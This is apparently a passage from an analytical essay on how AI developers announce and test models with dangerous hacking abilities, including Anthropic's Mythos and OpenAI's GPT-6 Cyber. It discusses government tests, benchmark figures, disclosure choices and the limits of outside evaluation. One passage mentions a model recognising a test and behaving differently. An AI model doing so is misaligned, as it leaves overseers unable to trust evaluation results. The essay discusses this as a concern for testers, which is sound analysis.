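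On 23 June an anonymous official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

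The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. The official said that finding the flaws quickly did not prove Mythos had got in, but did not say that it had failed to. Each account depends on one person, though, and Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that nobody has claimed an outsider broke into a real system. The public still does not know which systems the agencies tested, how many had flaws, what access and tools the testers gave the model, or whether anyone has fixed the flaws.

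The agencies have good reasons to keep these details secret, because a list of weaknesses in classified networks would be extremely useful to a foreign spy. That secrecy makes such tests a poor basis for a public claim. The government knew the details but could not publish them, and most people who repeated the claim did not know them. Warner's remark may have made the public more frightened without giving them any guidance on what to do, and it signaled to foreign governments that the systems were probably worth attacking.

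### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI spoke publicly much earlier about its next dangerous model. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in its safety rules. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra, but the ordinary version refused advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers could use the full capability.

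According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Critical model can find previously unknown flaws of any severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Competitors could therefore learn quite a lot from the announcement about what was possible, but very little about how to do it.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only some vetted customers of OpenAI's Daybreak Red programme could use it at first, and that all the programme's approved customers would get access within weeks. Astra had already brought most of the improvement on the ExploitGym benchmark.

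| Model | OpenAI's rating | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | High | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | 48.5% |

These are OpenAI's figures, and people who can use only the restricted version of a model cannot check such claims. ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that on another benchmark GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra, with the access OpenAI gives to Daybreak Blue customers, refused them all. A refusal shows that the safeguards are working but not what the model could do without them.

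Other claims are easier to check because OpenAI sent results to the people who maintain the software. It said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla rated as high severity and began to fix. It also said that GPT-6 Cyber had built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same testing system. OpenAI had sent the kernel maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, and other fixes were still in progress. The maintainers can judge whether the flaws they received are real, but they can't tell from the reports how much help the model had.

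OpenAI also let the security company Dragos test its less restricted models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective equipment, and OpenAI adjusted its safeguards afterwards. Outside testing was useful here, but OpenAI might have gotten the same benefit by telling only the government about the models. A public announcement also attracts attention, and OpenAI said that more groups were trying to imitate its models by collecting their answers. The announcement may not have caused this, since OpenAI had been selling access to good models for years.

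### Marketing, false alarms and outside tests

In October 2025, half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. The Mythos announcement invited the same suspicion. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model, and it may persuade governments to write rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 proved mostly unnecessary, and if developers raise too many false alarms, people may ignore a real one.

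More than 100 security specialists made a milder version of this objection in June 2026, when they asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Because they wanted access restored, they had a reason to play down the danger, just as Anthropic had a reason to play it up. They also warned against taking the best defensive tools away from defenders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were unexceptional.

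Independent testing is the best reply to the charge that such an announcement is marketing. The Next Web reports that UK AISI found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. CAISI's results also put Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Neither body sells AI models, and their findings show that the capability was real, even if announcing it was also good for Anthropic's business. The findings do not prove that Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview.

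A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an outside test can add. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. If it does, its developer announces this 90 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the developer makes the same claim 40 per cent of the time. The chance that an announced capability is real is then:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49

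Now suppose an independent test detects the capability in 90 per cent of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10 per cent of models that don't. A positive result raises the chance that the model has the capability from 49 to about 90 per cent. But if the developer can commission several tests and publish only the most favourable result, a model without the capability might pass half the time. A positive result would then raise the chance to only about 63 per cent.

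Real testers face other limits too. Unless a law says otherwise, the developer decides how much access they get and for how long. OpenAI worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which would make the test results a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A government can also shut testers out. When the American government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Britain's AISI lost access to both, although IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* says that allies could still use Mythos Preview.

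The same article says that CAISI, the American body that examines models, had been told to stop publishing its reports. No other source confirms this, and CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in September. If there was such an instruction, it did not cover Chinese models for long. A government might well be more willing to publish results about foreign models than about its own country's.

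For a model that finds software flaws, the fourth choice is usually the best. It gives the public a claim it has some reason to believe, and the developer can still keep the weights, the method and the unfixed flaws secret. The developer should tell the affected software makers first, because a report of the flaw helps them more than general publicity does.

### Customers, staff and research papers

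The comparison with state secrets works poorly for a company that has to make money. The Air Force could keep the F-117 in service for five years without telling the public because Congress paid for it. OpenAI needs customers, who will not buy a model they have never heard of, and investors, who want to see progress. To attract both, it announces its models and publishes benchmark scores, which give rivals some information that an air force would have kept secret.

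States also control who may know a secret, often by nationality. The June directive tried to restrict access to Anthropic's models this way, even for the company's own foreign employees. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that barring foreign nationals from such models would effectively stop an affected company from doing further AI research. A weapons laboratory can limit its hiring to citizens with security clearances, but AI companies recruit from around the world.

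Employees can also leave. Israel sent Vanunu to prison for 18 years, while an AI researcher who is unhappy or wants more money can usually join a competitor. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid this. Someone who leaves Anthropic cannot legally take its weights or confidential documents, but will remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge can save a rival months of work. Many researchers also want to keep publishing papers.
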